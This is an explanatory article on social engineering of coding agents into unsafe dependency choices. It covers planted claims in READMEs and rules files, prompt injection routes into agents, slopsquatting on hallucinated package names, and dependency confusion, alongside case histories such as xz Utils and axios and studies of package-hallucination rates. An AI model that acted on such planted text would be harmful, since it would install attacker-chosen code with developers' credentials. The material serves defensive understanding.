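# Social engineering of coding agents into unsafe dependency and security choices

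## How coding agents choose and install dependencies

Most software contains a lot of code that its developers did not write. Programmers publish reusable code in packages, and the packages a program needs to run are its dependencies. Developers list these and the versions they accept in a manifest, a file such as requirements.txt in Python or package.json in JavaScript. A package manager (pip for Python, npm for JavaScript, Cargo for Rust) reads the manifest and fetches the packages from a registry, a public store of installable packages. Python's registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is also called npm. Packages have their own dependencies, so installing one can mean trusting many people the developer doesn't know. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting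 79 third-party packages and 39 maintainers.

Developers used to choose dependencies themselves, with the help of documentation, forum answers and a package's reputation. They now leave many of these choices to coding agents, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until they finish a programming task. Social engineering means deceiving people into unsafe acts. Agents read much the same text that people do, so an attacker can try to deceive them in a similar way by writing false text for them to find.

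### The model and the harness

A coding agent consists of a model, which takes in text and produces text, and a harness, the program around the model that supplies its tools, permissions and system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's own). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." A model alone can only suggest an install command. The harness runs the command, returns the output to the model, and repeats the cycle. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the developer could run in a terminal, including package manager commands.

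The harness also determines who reviews a command before it runs. In the older arrangement, it asks the user, which is an unreliable check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers stopped a plainly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, while an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, but the approval rate comes from ordinary use.

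Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions in "auto mode", in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier by default allows the agent to install dependencies that a manifest already declares. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an early version of this rule in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). That version covered only manifests that the agent had not modified during the session, and it excluded package names that the agent picked itself, because those carry typosquatting and supply-chain risk. The distinction is sensible, but anyone who edited the manifest before the session began could have added a package that the rule allows.

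Users can add their own checks through hooks, which are programs that the harness runs at fixed points, such as before every shell command. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) emphasizes that a hook runs regardless of the model's judgment and can block a command. The choice of harness also matters because the same model can catch a bad install in one harness and carry it out in another.

### One setup task, step by step

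Suppose a developer copies a project from a code-hosting site and tells an agent, "set up this project." The agent first reads the README, which usually contains setup instructions, then the manifest, and perhaps a Makefile, which holds build commands. The harness may already have loaded a rules file, which contains standing instructions for working in that project.

The agent forms an install command from this text. It may copy a line from the README word for word, or tell the package manager to install everything in the manifest. In both cases, somebody else has already chosen the package names and versions.

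Sharma and his co-authors, at KTH in Stockholm, gave two agents 60 tasks that described a feature without mentioning a dependency, which left the choice to the agent. They then checked whether each agent's manifest allowed the latest release of the package. Claude Code with the model Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%). Most of the difference between ecosystems was explained by how the agents chose versions. When they used a command that looks up the current release, as they mostly did for npm and PyPI packages, Sharma and colleagues found no outdated versions. No such command exists for GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps in automated build workflows. Both agents wrote those version numbers from memory, and every run declared an outdated version.

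An outdated version is not necessarily vulnerable, and the agents sometimes chose an older release deliberately for compatibility. The experiment still separates two sources of an agent's beliefs about packages, the model's training and the agent's lookups. Lookups can also be misleading. For example, DeepSeek twice consulted a search service whose index was out of date.

The package manager then resolves the command by matching names and version requirements to particular files. An exact pin such as requests==2.31.0 accepts one release, while a range such as requests>=2.31.0 lets the package manager install a newer one. The command or the manifest can also add places to search beyond the public registry, as companies routinely do for their private packages. The *pip install* page from PyPA, the group that maintains pip, says that pip checks all locations without giving any of them priority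 and takes the "best" match. In practice, this is the package with the highest version number, whichever server offers it.

A wrong choice of package becomes dangerous at installation, because many packages contain install-time code, which runs before anyone uses the package. A Python package distributed as source code can run setup.py, a Rust package can run a build script, and npm packages can declare scripts to run before, during and after the install. This code has legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for the local machine, but it runs with the developer's permissions. Bagmar and Saraf point out that the agent's process also inherits the developer's whole environment, including API keys and cloud credentials.

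npm has recently narrowed this opening. Since version 12, which GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm no longer runs install scripts from dependencies unless the project explicitly allows them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) extends the block to native builds that npm used to start on its own, without any script in the package. The security company Socket notes that pnpm, an alternative package manager for JavaScript, had made the same change earlier, in its version 10. Under npm's new default an unapproved script does not stop the install: npm skips the script, prints a warning and finishes.

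Even when install scripts are blocked, a bad package's code can run later. Agents normally verify their work, and the obvious way to verify a setup is to import the project's main module, which loads its dependencies and runs code in them. In one of Bagmar and Saraf's scenarios, the test package did nothing until that first import, when it sent the names of the machine's environment variables to a server the researchers controlled. The agent then reported that setup was complete.

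### What a safe install requires

Bagmar and Saraf name three properties that every installed package should have. It should be *intended*, meaning that it is the package the developer needs and not another with a plausible name. It should be *authentic*, meaning that it comes from a trusted registry and not from an attacker's server. It should also be *safe*, which here means only that the requested version has no known, unpatched vulnerability. A package can have any two of these properties and lack the third. For example, the right version of the right package can come from an attacker's server, and a trusted registry will deliver an old release with a published flaw to anyone who requests it.

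Package managers do not ordinarily check that a package is the one the developer meant, comes from a trustworthy source and has no known flaws. A package manager can establish that a name exists but has no record of what the developer meant, so a misspelled name that somebody has registered resolves just as the correct one would. Encryption protects the download, and a recorded hash (a digital fingerprint of the file) can show that the file has not changed, but neither is evidence that the server is trustworthy. npm 12 does refuse dependencies that come from code repositories or arbitrary web addresses unless the user permits them. Bagmar and Saraf observed that pip and Cargo print no security advisories during an install, while npm prints them only after the package is on disk.

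The harness could check a package before installing it, but Bagmar and Saraf found that none of the four they examined (Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor) looked up the package, its source or its known vulnerabilities. All four depended on the model's reasoning or on a person. Claude Code's automated review now covers part of the source problem. By default, Anthropic instructs the classifier to block installs that bypass a company's internal registry, if the user has told it about one, and changes that point a registry setting at an outside host with no evident connection to the task. The classifier is a second model that relies on its own judgment rather than a lookup. To prevent hostile text from manipulating it, Anthropic also strips file contents from the classifier requests that Claude Code itself sends, so the classifier judges the install command without seeing the README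 behind it.

It is uncertain how much worse this is than having a person at the keyboard. Bagmar and Saraf argue that people at least pause before pressing Enter, and may then notice an odd name or an unfamiliar server. But they did not compare agents with people, and the approval figures from Claude Code suggest that the pause often does little.

### Three attacks on names and sources

Typosquatting means registering a package under a slight misspelling of a popular package's name. The victim may mistype the name or copy the misspelling from a file.

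Dependency confusion means getting a package manager to fetch a public or outside package in place of the intended one with the same name. It exploits the resolution rule described above. If a company's private package is at version 1.2 and an attacker publishes version 99 under the same name somewhere pip also searches, pip selects the attacker's.

Slopsquatting depends on package hallucination, a model's reference to a package that does not exist. The attacker registers a name that models are known to invent and waits for a person or agent to install it. The word combines "slop", slang for low-quality AI output, with "typosquatting". Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, suggested it in April 2025 to Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package managers. Nesbitt then credited Larson with the name in a Mastodon post and called the practice "the AI brother of typosquatting"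 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some models invent package names far more often than others.

### Planted claims

A planted claim is a false or misleading statement that an attacker puts where an agent will read it, so that the agent chooses the package or practice the attacker wants. For example, a README might present an attacker's server as the project's normal package source, or a web page might describe an abandoned library as the current standard. An agent that acts on either claim is still doing the task the developer gave it, which is to install dependencies.

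That separates a planted claim from an explicit malicious command hidden in text, the classic form of prompt injection. Anthropic's glossary defines prompt injection as hostile instructions in a file, web page or tool result that try to make the agent do things the user did not request. A hidden order to upload the developer's passwords, for example, visibly conflicts with a request to set up a project. The difference seems to matter in practice. Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment by Qu and colleagues in which explicit instructions never succeeded against strong defenses, while the same payload, placed in documentation that the agent reused, succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of attempts.

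The boundary between commands and claims is not sharp. An install line in a README is phrased as a command, but it works as a claim about what the project needs, and a reader cannot tell from its form whether that claim is honest.

A coding agent can invent a package name or recall an outdated version without anyone deceiving it. The usual result is a failed install or an old library. In slopsquatting, an attacker exploits such mistakes by registering a package under a name that agents invent, rather than by persuading the agent.

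Compromising a genuine package is a different kind of attack, because everything the agent read may have been true. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular Python library. Bagmar and Saraf reported over 119,000 downloads in under three hours. Anyone who installed the library then was using the right name, the official registry and a version with no published vulnerability. Willison pointed out on the day of the attack that a rule allowing installs from an existing manifest does not protect against this if the manifest does not pin the version.

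False or mistaken information can enter an agent's decisions at several points:

| Where the information sits | How it reaches the agent | Decision it can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Model memory | The model retains it from training; no lookup takes place | Which package name or version to write when the project does not settle the matter |
| Project documentation, including manifests and build files | The agent reads it at the start of a setup task | The name, version and registry in the install command |
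| Rules files and skills (downloadable bundles of instructions, sometimes with scripts) | The harness loads rules files as standing instructions, and skills when they appear relevant | Preferred libraries and security practices, across many tasks |
| Package pages | The agent looks a package up at its registry | Whether this is the right package, and which release is current |
| Web documentation and forum answers | The agent searches the web or opens a page | Which library suits the task and how to configure it |
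| Issues and pull requests (bug reports and proposed changes) | The agent reads them while fixing a bug or reviewing code | Which fix to apply, and whether to accept a changed dependency |
| Existing code | The agent reads nearby files and follows their conventions | Which libraries and security checks to reuse, or to leave out |

These routes require different levels of access. To change a rules file, an attacker needs write access to the project or a maintainer who accepts the change. On most public projects anyone can open an issue, and anyone can publish a web page. Training data is harder to target, but a slopsquatter can exploit what a model already produces without altering the model.

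Most of the file and web routes are known to be open to hostile text. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight widely used coding agents and found that an attacker who controlled the project folder could insert instructions through rules files in all eight, in seven of them without notice to the user. Hostile text could also enter all eight agents through file contents, and four through web search results. The tests covered injected commands, on versions that vendors may have changed since. They did not cover whether an agent would believe a false statement about a library that reached it by one of these routes.

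## Documented attacks that persuaded human developers

Attackers misled developers about packages long before coding agents existed, and investigators have reconstructed several of these attacks in detail. The press calls nearly all of them supply-chain attacks, but that label also covers cases where an attacker stole a credential or abused an automated build without having to convince anyone. Planted claims are attempts to convince, so the attacks that deceived a person are a better guide to what might work on an agent.

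### Misspelled names

The best count of deceived developers comes from a bachelor's thesis. In 2015 Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, began registering misleading package names on PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. He registered 214 names in total, according to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*. An algorithm generated 166 of them, and Tschacher chose the rest by guessing likely misspellings. Each package contained a program that reported the installation to him and warned the user about the mistake. Between early November 2015 and late January 2016, the program ran 45,334 times on 17,289 different machines.

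*Typosquatting in package repositories* (Edge, 2016) reports that PyPI accounted for 15,221 of those machines and npm for only 525. About 43% of the installers had administrative rights, which would have given a real attacker control of the whole computer. In a second phase, Tschacher registered wrong names that real users had typed, and Edge reports that these were installed often.

Bagmar and Saraf overstate the result when they describe it as 45,334 installations in two weeks. That figure counts runs of the program, and one installation could trigger several. The two phases also lasted about two months in total. The number of machines is the better measure, at roughly 80 per name. Scripts rather than people probably made some of the mistakes, since about a tenth of the addresses that Tschacher could trace to a hostname belonged to Amazon's cloud. The count also cannot give an error rate,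 because nobody knows how many people typed the correct names over the same period.

Such mistakes are still common. Python programmers import the library scikit-learn under the name sklearn, and many try to install it under that name too. Bagmar and Saraf found that a placeholder package called sklearn, which tells users to install scikit-learn instead, had about 1.77 million downloads in 30 days in mid-2026. They also found a misspelling of the popular package tqdm in more than 960 requirements files on GitHub. Once a manifest contains a wrong name, every later install from it repeats the mistake, whether a person or a program runs the command.

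### Dependency confusion

In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan reported that he had used dependency confusion, which does not require a typing mistake, to run his own code inside more than 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal. According to Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer*, he published packages with the same names as the companies' internal packages but higher version numbers. MacRumors (2021) notes that the companies received them automatically, "with no social engineering".

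The companies had no check that tied each internal name to an internal source. CNCF TAG Security's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks, traces the problem to package manager settings and classifies the cause as closest to negligence. Birsan was testing the companies' defenses and disclosed the weakness himself. He earned over $130,000 in rewards, according to *10th February 2021* (2021) on Simon Willison's Weblog.

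An attacker used the same weakness against PyTorch, a machine-learning library, in December 2022. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, depended on a package called torchtriton that PyTorch hosted on its own server. The attacker uploaded another package named torchtriton to PyPI, and pip installed that one. PyTorch said this happened because PyPI takes precedence over other sources, but PyPA's documentation describes no such priority, so the attacker's copy probably had the higher version number.

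Linux users who installed a nightly build with pip between December 25 and 30 received the false package. It contained a program that uploaded environment variables, SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. The program ran only when other code imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so there may have been fewer thefts than installations. The package's creator later denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data, according to Wiz (2022). PyTorch replaced torchtriton with a dependency called pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder package on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

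Neither case required anyone to tell the developers something false. They ran their usual commands, and the package manager followed its rules. An agent that runs the same command gets the same package, however skeptical it is about what it reads.

### Gaining a maintainer's trust

Few people install an unknown package, but an attacker who controls a popular one can reach its users through the next update. One way to get control is to ask the maintainer for it. In 2018, event-stream, a JavaScript package for handling streams of data, averaged about two million downloads a week, according to Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*. Its original author, Dominic Tarr, had barely changed it for a couple of years. According to Snyk, a security company, a stranger offered to help maintain the package, and Tarr agreed and gave them publishing rights.

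On September 9 the new maintainer added a dependency that brought malicious code into event-stream. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the code targeted a cryptocurrency wallet called Copay and had no effect anywhere else. It looked for accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and tried to steal their private keys. Copay at first believed that none of its public releases contained the code, then confirmed that several did.

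Tarr believed he was handing a neglected project to a volunteer. Users who installed the package in the ordinary way got no notice that it had changed hands. The code was found only after a developer investigated a strange deprecation warning in another program, and npm's security team heard of it on November 26, eleven weeks after the dependency appeared. CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* roughly estimates that over 12 million downloads contained the code, though very few of those can have reached a Copay developer.

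The attack on xz Utils, a compression library widely used on Linux, took much longer. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained the library. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the campaign from public records. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a harmless patch, then went on to contribute useful work. From April 2022 two other correspondents complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand the project over to someone else. Collin answered that long-term mental health issues limited what he could do, and that this was an unpaid hobby project. By the end of June he was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer. Many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches, so the attacker probably invented these people to pressure Collin.

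By December 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and published a first release the following March. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined 1,020 code changes and 307 mailing-list messages and found that Jia Tan spent most of 2023 on maintenance such as translations and the build system. Jia Tan added the backdoor in February 2024. It would have let the attacker run commands on certain Linux systems through OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins. Jia Tan then pressed Linux distributions to adopt the new version.

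Jia Tan hid the malicious code in binary test files, which reviewers rarely inspect. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public repository. Release archives often differ from repositories for harmless reasons, so the difference did not look suspicious. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 because remote logins were using too much processing power. By then it had reached only a few early-release distributions, and Red Hat reported that the attack affected "a very limited set" of systems.

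For more than two years, nearly everything Collin could see fit his opinion that Jia Tan was a competent, reliable contributor. An earlier review of the contributions would have found few problems. Collin was wrong about Jia Tan's purpose, and inspecting the code could not have shown him that before the backdoor arrived.

### Fake companies and job interviews

The attackers who took over axios in March 2026 needed only about two weeks. Axios is a JavaScript library for web requests, with more than 100 million downloads a week. Solar Designer (2026) quotes its lead maintainer's post-mortem at length in *Re*, a post to a security mailing list. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited the maintainer to a Slack workspace with the company's branding, believable channels, and what he later took to be fake profiles of its staff and of other open-source maintainers. In a video meeting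 that followed, with several apparent participants, he saw a message that something on his system was out of date. He assumed the missing item was related to the meeting software and installed it, which gave the attackers his npm credentials and remote access to his computer.

At 00:21 UTC on March 31, the attackers published the first of two malicious axios releases. Users and outside researchers noticed within about 40 minutes, but the attackers used the stolen account to delete the users' warnings. Another axios contributor pointed out the deletions and contacted npm, which removed the releases at 03:15. Datadog Security Labs notes that the previous genuine release had gone through the project's automated publishing system, while the malicious ones came directly from the maintainer's account. Nothing blocked releases that bypassed the automated system. The malicious releases installed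 a remote-access program on victims' machines, although bugs in the Windows and Linux versions limited the damage.

The Axios incident therefore combines two kinds of attack. The attackers deceived the maintainer, but Axios users simply received a new version from the official registry under the package's correct name.

Google attributed the axios attack to North Korea on the day it happened, in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026, as MeriTalk reported, Amazon linked the same group to three earlier incidents. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* attributes the compromises of typo-crypto in March 2025 and of debug and chalk in September 2025 to the group with medium confidence, based on similar methods, reused code and shared infrastructure. AWS says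 that the attackers deceived trusted maintainers in the debug, chalk and axios cases, and it corrected the report in August to make clear that this statement did not extend to typo-crypto. It does not describe the story the attackers used for debug and chalk. AWS cites an estimate that those two packages affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours. Typo-crypto had few downloads, and AWS considers it a likely rehearsal.

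North Korean attackers also pose as employers. In a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls "graphalgo", they invited cryptocurrency developers to fake job interviews and set them coding tests that installed malicious packages on their machines. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, the group he also holds responsible for PromptMink, a later campaign whose packages reached a project through a coding agent. Candidates believe the test is part of a normal application, so running a stranger's code seems natural, and they have a strong reason not to object. Running the test on an isolated machine would limit the harm, but the candidate has to choose to do so. Pezo gives no figures for victims or losses.

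### Stolen credentials and abused builds

Some of the best-known attacks on popular packages involved little or no persuasion. In December 2024 attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, an AI library that had almost 60 million downloads, according to Schneier on Security's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024). The releases downloaded a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines.

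PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that the attackers first tampered with stored files that the project's automated build reused, so the project's own publishing system released the malware. They then used an old publishing token that the project had never revoked. Bagmar and Saraf mention that the attack involved a pull request with the innocent title "docs: readme". The title probably mattered little, because the attackers were exploiting a known flaw in the automated workflow and did not need a reviewer's approval.

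Users of Ultralytics trusted an official release and installed it without comparing it with the public source code. Gooding (2024) reports in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* that users later noticed the release differed from the source, and that one of them saw processor use reach 100%. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) report in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours in total.

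The LiteLLM attack of March 2026 began with Trivy, a security scanner. Akamai reports that attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's repository and stole an access token. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build process, and the compromised scanner exposed LiteLLM's publishing credentials. The attackers used these to upload two malicious releases directly to PyPI. The releases searched users' machines for SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords.

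The attack came to light because a bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until it crashed a researcher's machine, according to Integrity360. Callum McMahon, who reported the malware to PyPI, used Claude to confirm it after a person had noticed that something was wrong (Simon Willison's Weblog, *26th March 2026*, 2026).

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the releases were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI ran the servers and published the intermediate times. By comparing downloads in that window with LiteLLM's normal traffic, PyPI also estimated that 40% to 50% of all installs fetched the latest version without pinning a version. For this reason, PyPI recommends cooldowns, which delay the installation of new releases. The estimate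 assumes that traffic was steady through the week, but it is one of the few figures in these cases that relates the number of exposed installs to a total. It measures how common automatic updating is and doesn't measure how easily people are deceived.

### What the record leaves out

Case reports cover only attacks that someone discovered, often by accident. The event-stream attack produced an unexpected warning, the xz Utils backdoor slowed logins, the Ultralytics malware overloaded processors, and the LiteLLM malware crashed a computer. An attack without such side effects might never have been discovered. Connections between known attacks can also take a long time to emerge. After typo-crypto was discovered, more than a year passed before Amazon publicly linked it to the group behind the axios attack.

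Public accounts also leave out failed attempts. The attackers behind the axios compromise probably approached other maintainers, since the post-mortem describes similar campaigns, but nobody has published how many ignored the invitation or left the meeting. Without that number, we can't tell from the axios case whether the trick works on one maintainer in two or one in a thousand. Przymus and Durieux similarly acknowledge that xz Utils is a single case. Descriptions of the attackers' reasoning are also mostly inference, because they come from victims, registries and security companies.

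These cases are therefore good evidence that a particular cue can persuade a competent developer. They are poor evidence about which cue works best.

### Which cues could reach an agent

The cases involve five main cues, and some attacks used more than one:

| Cue | Where it worked | Form in which an agent could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of name | Tschacher's misspelled packages | A plausible name in a README or manifest |
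| Apparent authority | The axios meeting; fake job interviews | A page or file that presents itself as official |
| Accumulated reputation | xz Utils; to a lesser degree event-stream | Commit histories, download counts, well-known package names |
| Urgency | The complaints to Collin | An issue or notice demanding an immediate change |
| Routine | The update prompt in the axios meeting; coding tests | Ordinary setup instructions |

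The classification requires some judgment. The axios maintainer, for example, trusted the people in the meeting, but he installed the program because he thought it was a normal update. The table excludes Birsan's tests, torchtriton, Ultralytics and LiteLLM because they did not depend on persuading anyone, although all of them spread through routine installation.

The tactic of using familiar names applies directly to agents, since a name is only text. Agents may still respond differently from people, because they do not mistype and they catch most obvious misspellings. They do miss some plausible variants.

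Attackers can also use false authority against coding agents, but not in all the same ways. The axios attackers relied on a live meeting and a social setting that had taken days to build, and an agent setting up a project doesn't attend meetings. It does read documents presented as coming from a company or project. Faking these takes much less work than faking a team, and the agent may have no independent way to check them.

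Collin came to trust Jia Tan because they had cooperated privately, and because he was exhausted and hoped for relief from unpaid work. An agent choosing a library has no such relationship with the maintainer, but it can see signs of reputation, such as a long commit history or a familiar maintainer's name. AWS warns that attackers can now use generative AI to mass-produce convincing documentation, commit histories and invented maintainers. Attackers could then imitate, at least on the surface and in far less time, the kind of reputation that Jia Tan took more than two years to build.

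Urgent complaints swayed Collin partly because he felt responsible for disappointed users. An agent can read the same complaints, but it would take an experiment to show whether their wording changes what it installs.

Attacks that exploit routine need the least adaptation to work on coding agents. The attackers who targeted the axios maintainer spent two weeks creating a situation where installing something seemed normal, but an agent with a setup task is in that situation from the start.

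## How often models invent package names, and who registers them

Tschacher had to guess which names people would mistype. A slopsquatter has an easier job, because anyone can ask a language model programming questions and check which packages in its answers don't exist. But registering an invented name helps the attacker only if a model produces that name again and a person or agent then installs the package. Researchers have measured how often models invent names and how often the names recur, but they know much less about who registers them.

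### An early test with an empty package

Almost two years before the word slopsquatting appeared, the security researcher Lanyado (2023) warned in *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* that attackers could use ChatGPT's mistakes to get malicious packages onto developers' machines. In that study, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended at least one nonexistent package in answer to almost 30% of 457 questions. For a follow-up, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado put 47,803 how-to questions about five programming languages to four models and reported rates from 22.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 64.5% for Gemini Pro. Many of the names invented for Go and .NET would have been useless to an attacker because they fell under addresses or prefixes that already belonged to someone.

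One of the invented Python names sounded like the package for a command-line tool made by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The real tool comes in a package with a different name. Lanyado uploaded an empty package to PyPI under the invented name, and a dummy package under a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. After three months, the empty package had more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado considered authentic. An article on DeepLearning.AI's website, *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024.

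Either number is large for an empty package, but as the article points out, it is unclear whether AI-generated code led to the downloads. A person who knew the tool could easily have guessed the wrong package name, just as people guess sklearn. Lanyado also found the install command in the README of an Alibaba research repository, and anyone who followed that README would have downloaded the package without consulting a model. Once somebody has copied an invented name into documentation or a skill, it can spread without further mistakes by a model.

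### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), the standard reference for later work, tested 16 models on Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. For the other half, a language model turned descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks.

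Import statements don't reliably show which packages a piece of code needs, because a module can have a different name from the package that contains it. The sklearn module, for example, is in the scikit-learn package. Spracklen and colleagues therefore collected names from install commands, which appeared in only 7% of the output, and from two follow-up questions to each model. They showed the model its own code and asked which packages the code required, then separately repeated the original task and asked which packages it would require. They counted any name missing from the PyPI and npm package lists of January 10, 2024 as invented. If an attacker had already registered an invented name by then, it counted as real, so the method could miss some of the most dangerous cases.

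The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named and open models invented 21.7%. All three commercial models came from OpenAI, so the 5.2% average covers only one company's products. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, and the best open model had a rate of 13.63%.

To see whether the mistakes were random, Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. Of the invented names, 43% came back in all ten runs and 39% never came back. The test covered only four models and only Python, and it repeated the exact wording of each prompt, which real users would not do. Even so, it shows that an attacker could find many names that a model produces reliably. Restricting the models to their more probable words did not reduce the errors, which suggests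 that an invented name is often the model's most probable answer rather than a product of random sampling.

The 16 models produced 205,474 distinct invented names, and 81% of those names came from a single model. Most did not look like typing errors. Of the invented Python names, only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package, and nearly half differed from the closest real name by six characters or more. A filter designed to catch typosquatting would therefore miss most of them. Real JavaScript packages recommended for the wrong language accounted for 8.7% of the invented Python names, and packages deleted from PyPI accounted for almost none.

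### Five newer models and a corrected count

In April 2026 the independent researcher Churilov (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Churilov collected one answer per prompt, 199,840 in all. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist.

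These figures come from the fourth version of the paper, published in November 2026. Earlier versions gave a range of 4.62% to 6.10%, which was too high for every model, mainly because Churilov had counted correct import names as invented packages. Churilov had also checked the answers against package lists from 2025, and so counted packages that appeared between those lists and the test as invented. The earlier counts also included strings that no registry would accept as a name.

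The corrections lowered the count of invented mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1,394 to 1,098. They removed 189 import names of real packages, 51 mentions of packages that already existed when the model answered, 44 impossible names, 11 mentions that Churilov could not settle, and one spelling variant of a real package.

For the new count, Churilov queried the live registries on November 7 and 8, 2026, using two independent methods for each registry. Churilov counted a name as absent only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and recorded it as unknown if the methods disagreed. If a package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer. Churilov treated the name as real if the package was older than the answer, and as invented and later registered by somebody if it was newer.

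Some errors probably remain. Churilov matched import names to packages using a table of about 1,157 common cases, so rarer mismatches still count as invented names. The program may also have missed some inventions, because it did not detect install commands for several other package managers or names that appeared only in requirements files.

The unresolved import names may also affect the comparison between Python and JavaScript. All five models had higher rates in Python, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points, whereas Spracklen and colleagues found the opposite. Churilov argues that the difference is real because it remained after the correction. But mismatches between module and package names occur mainly in Python, so an incomplete correction would inflate the Python rate more.

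### Have the models improved?

Churilov concludes that the 2026 models invent package names about as often as the best commercial models of 2024, and that the large gap between open and commercial models has closed. The rates are consistent with this, but the two studies collected package names differently. Churilov describes the extraction as following Spracklen and colleagues' approach, but took names from install commands and import statements, while they mostly asked the models for lists. A model asked to list packages may include doubtful ones that it would not have used in code. Rates near 5% in both studies therefore do not show that commercial models' rate stayed the same over the two years.

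The evidence that open models improved is stronger, because a fall from 21.7% to DeepSeek's 4.80% is probably too large for a change of method to explain. But that result covers only one model, and Churilov is not certain which one, because DeepSeek's service was nominally running V3.2 while some responses identified a newer model. Churilov also warns that smaller open models, which many people run on their own computers, may still invent names as often as they did in 2024.

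The results also don't cover the newest commercial models. Sharma and colleagues, for example, tested agents running Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both newer than any model in Churilov's sample. The old prompts have been public since January 2025, so some of the models may have seen them in training, which could make their results look better than they should.

### The unit of measurement

The ranking of the five models depends on what one counts. Churilov reports the share of package mentions that are invented and the share of all prompts that led to at least one invented name. GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate by the first measure and the best by the second:

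| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of all prompts with an invented name | Refusals | Share of answered prompts with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.71% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.14% |

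The first four columns are Churilov's, and the last is calculated from them. GPT-5.4-mini declined or gave no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts. These responses cannot contain an invented package, so they lower the model's rate per prompt. Out of 10,000 prompts, it would answer about 6,849 and invent a name in 215 of those answers, or 3.14%. That rate among answered prompts ranks third of the five.

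The remaining differences between the columns arise because some models name more packages per answer. Churilov's totals imply that Sonnet 4.6 named about 1.06 packages per answered prompt and GPT-5.4-mini about 0.71. A smaller share of Sonnet's packages were invented, but because it named more of them, its answers were slightly more likely to contain an invented one.

The rate per answered prompt comes closest to the risk for a developer who installs whatever an answer recommends. Comparing models by this rate is not perfectly fair, because GPT-5.4-mini may have refused an unusual mix of prompts. Churilov also ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. The rates per mention for Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini are so close that their order could be due to chance.

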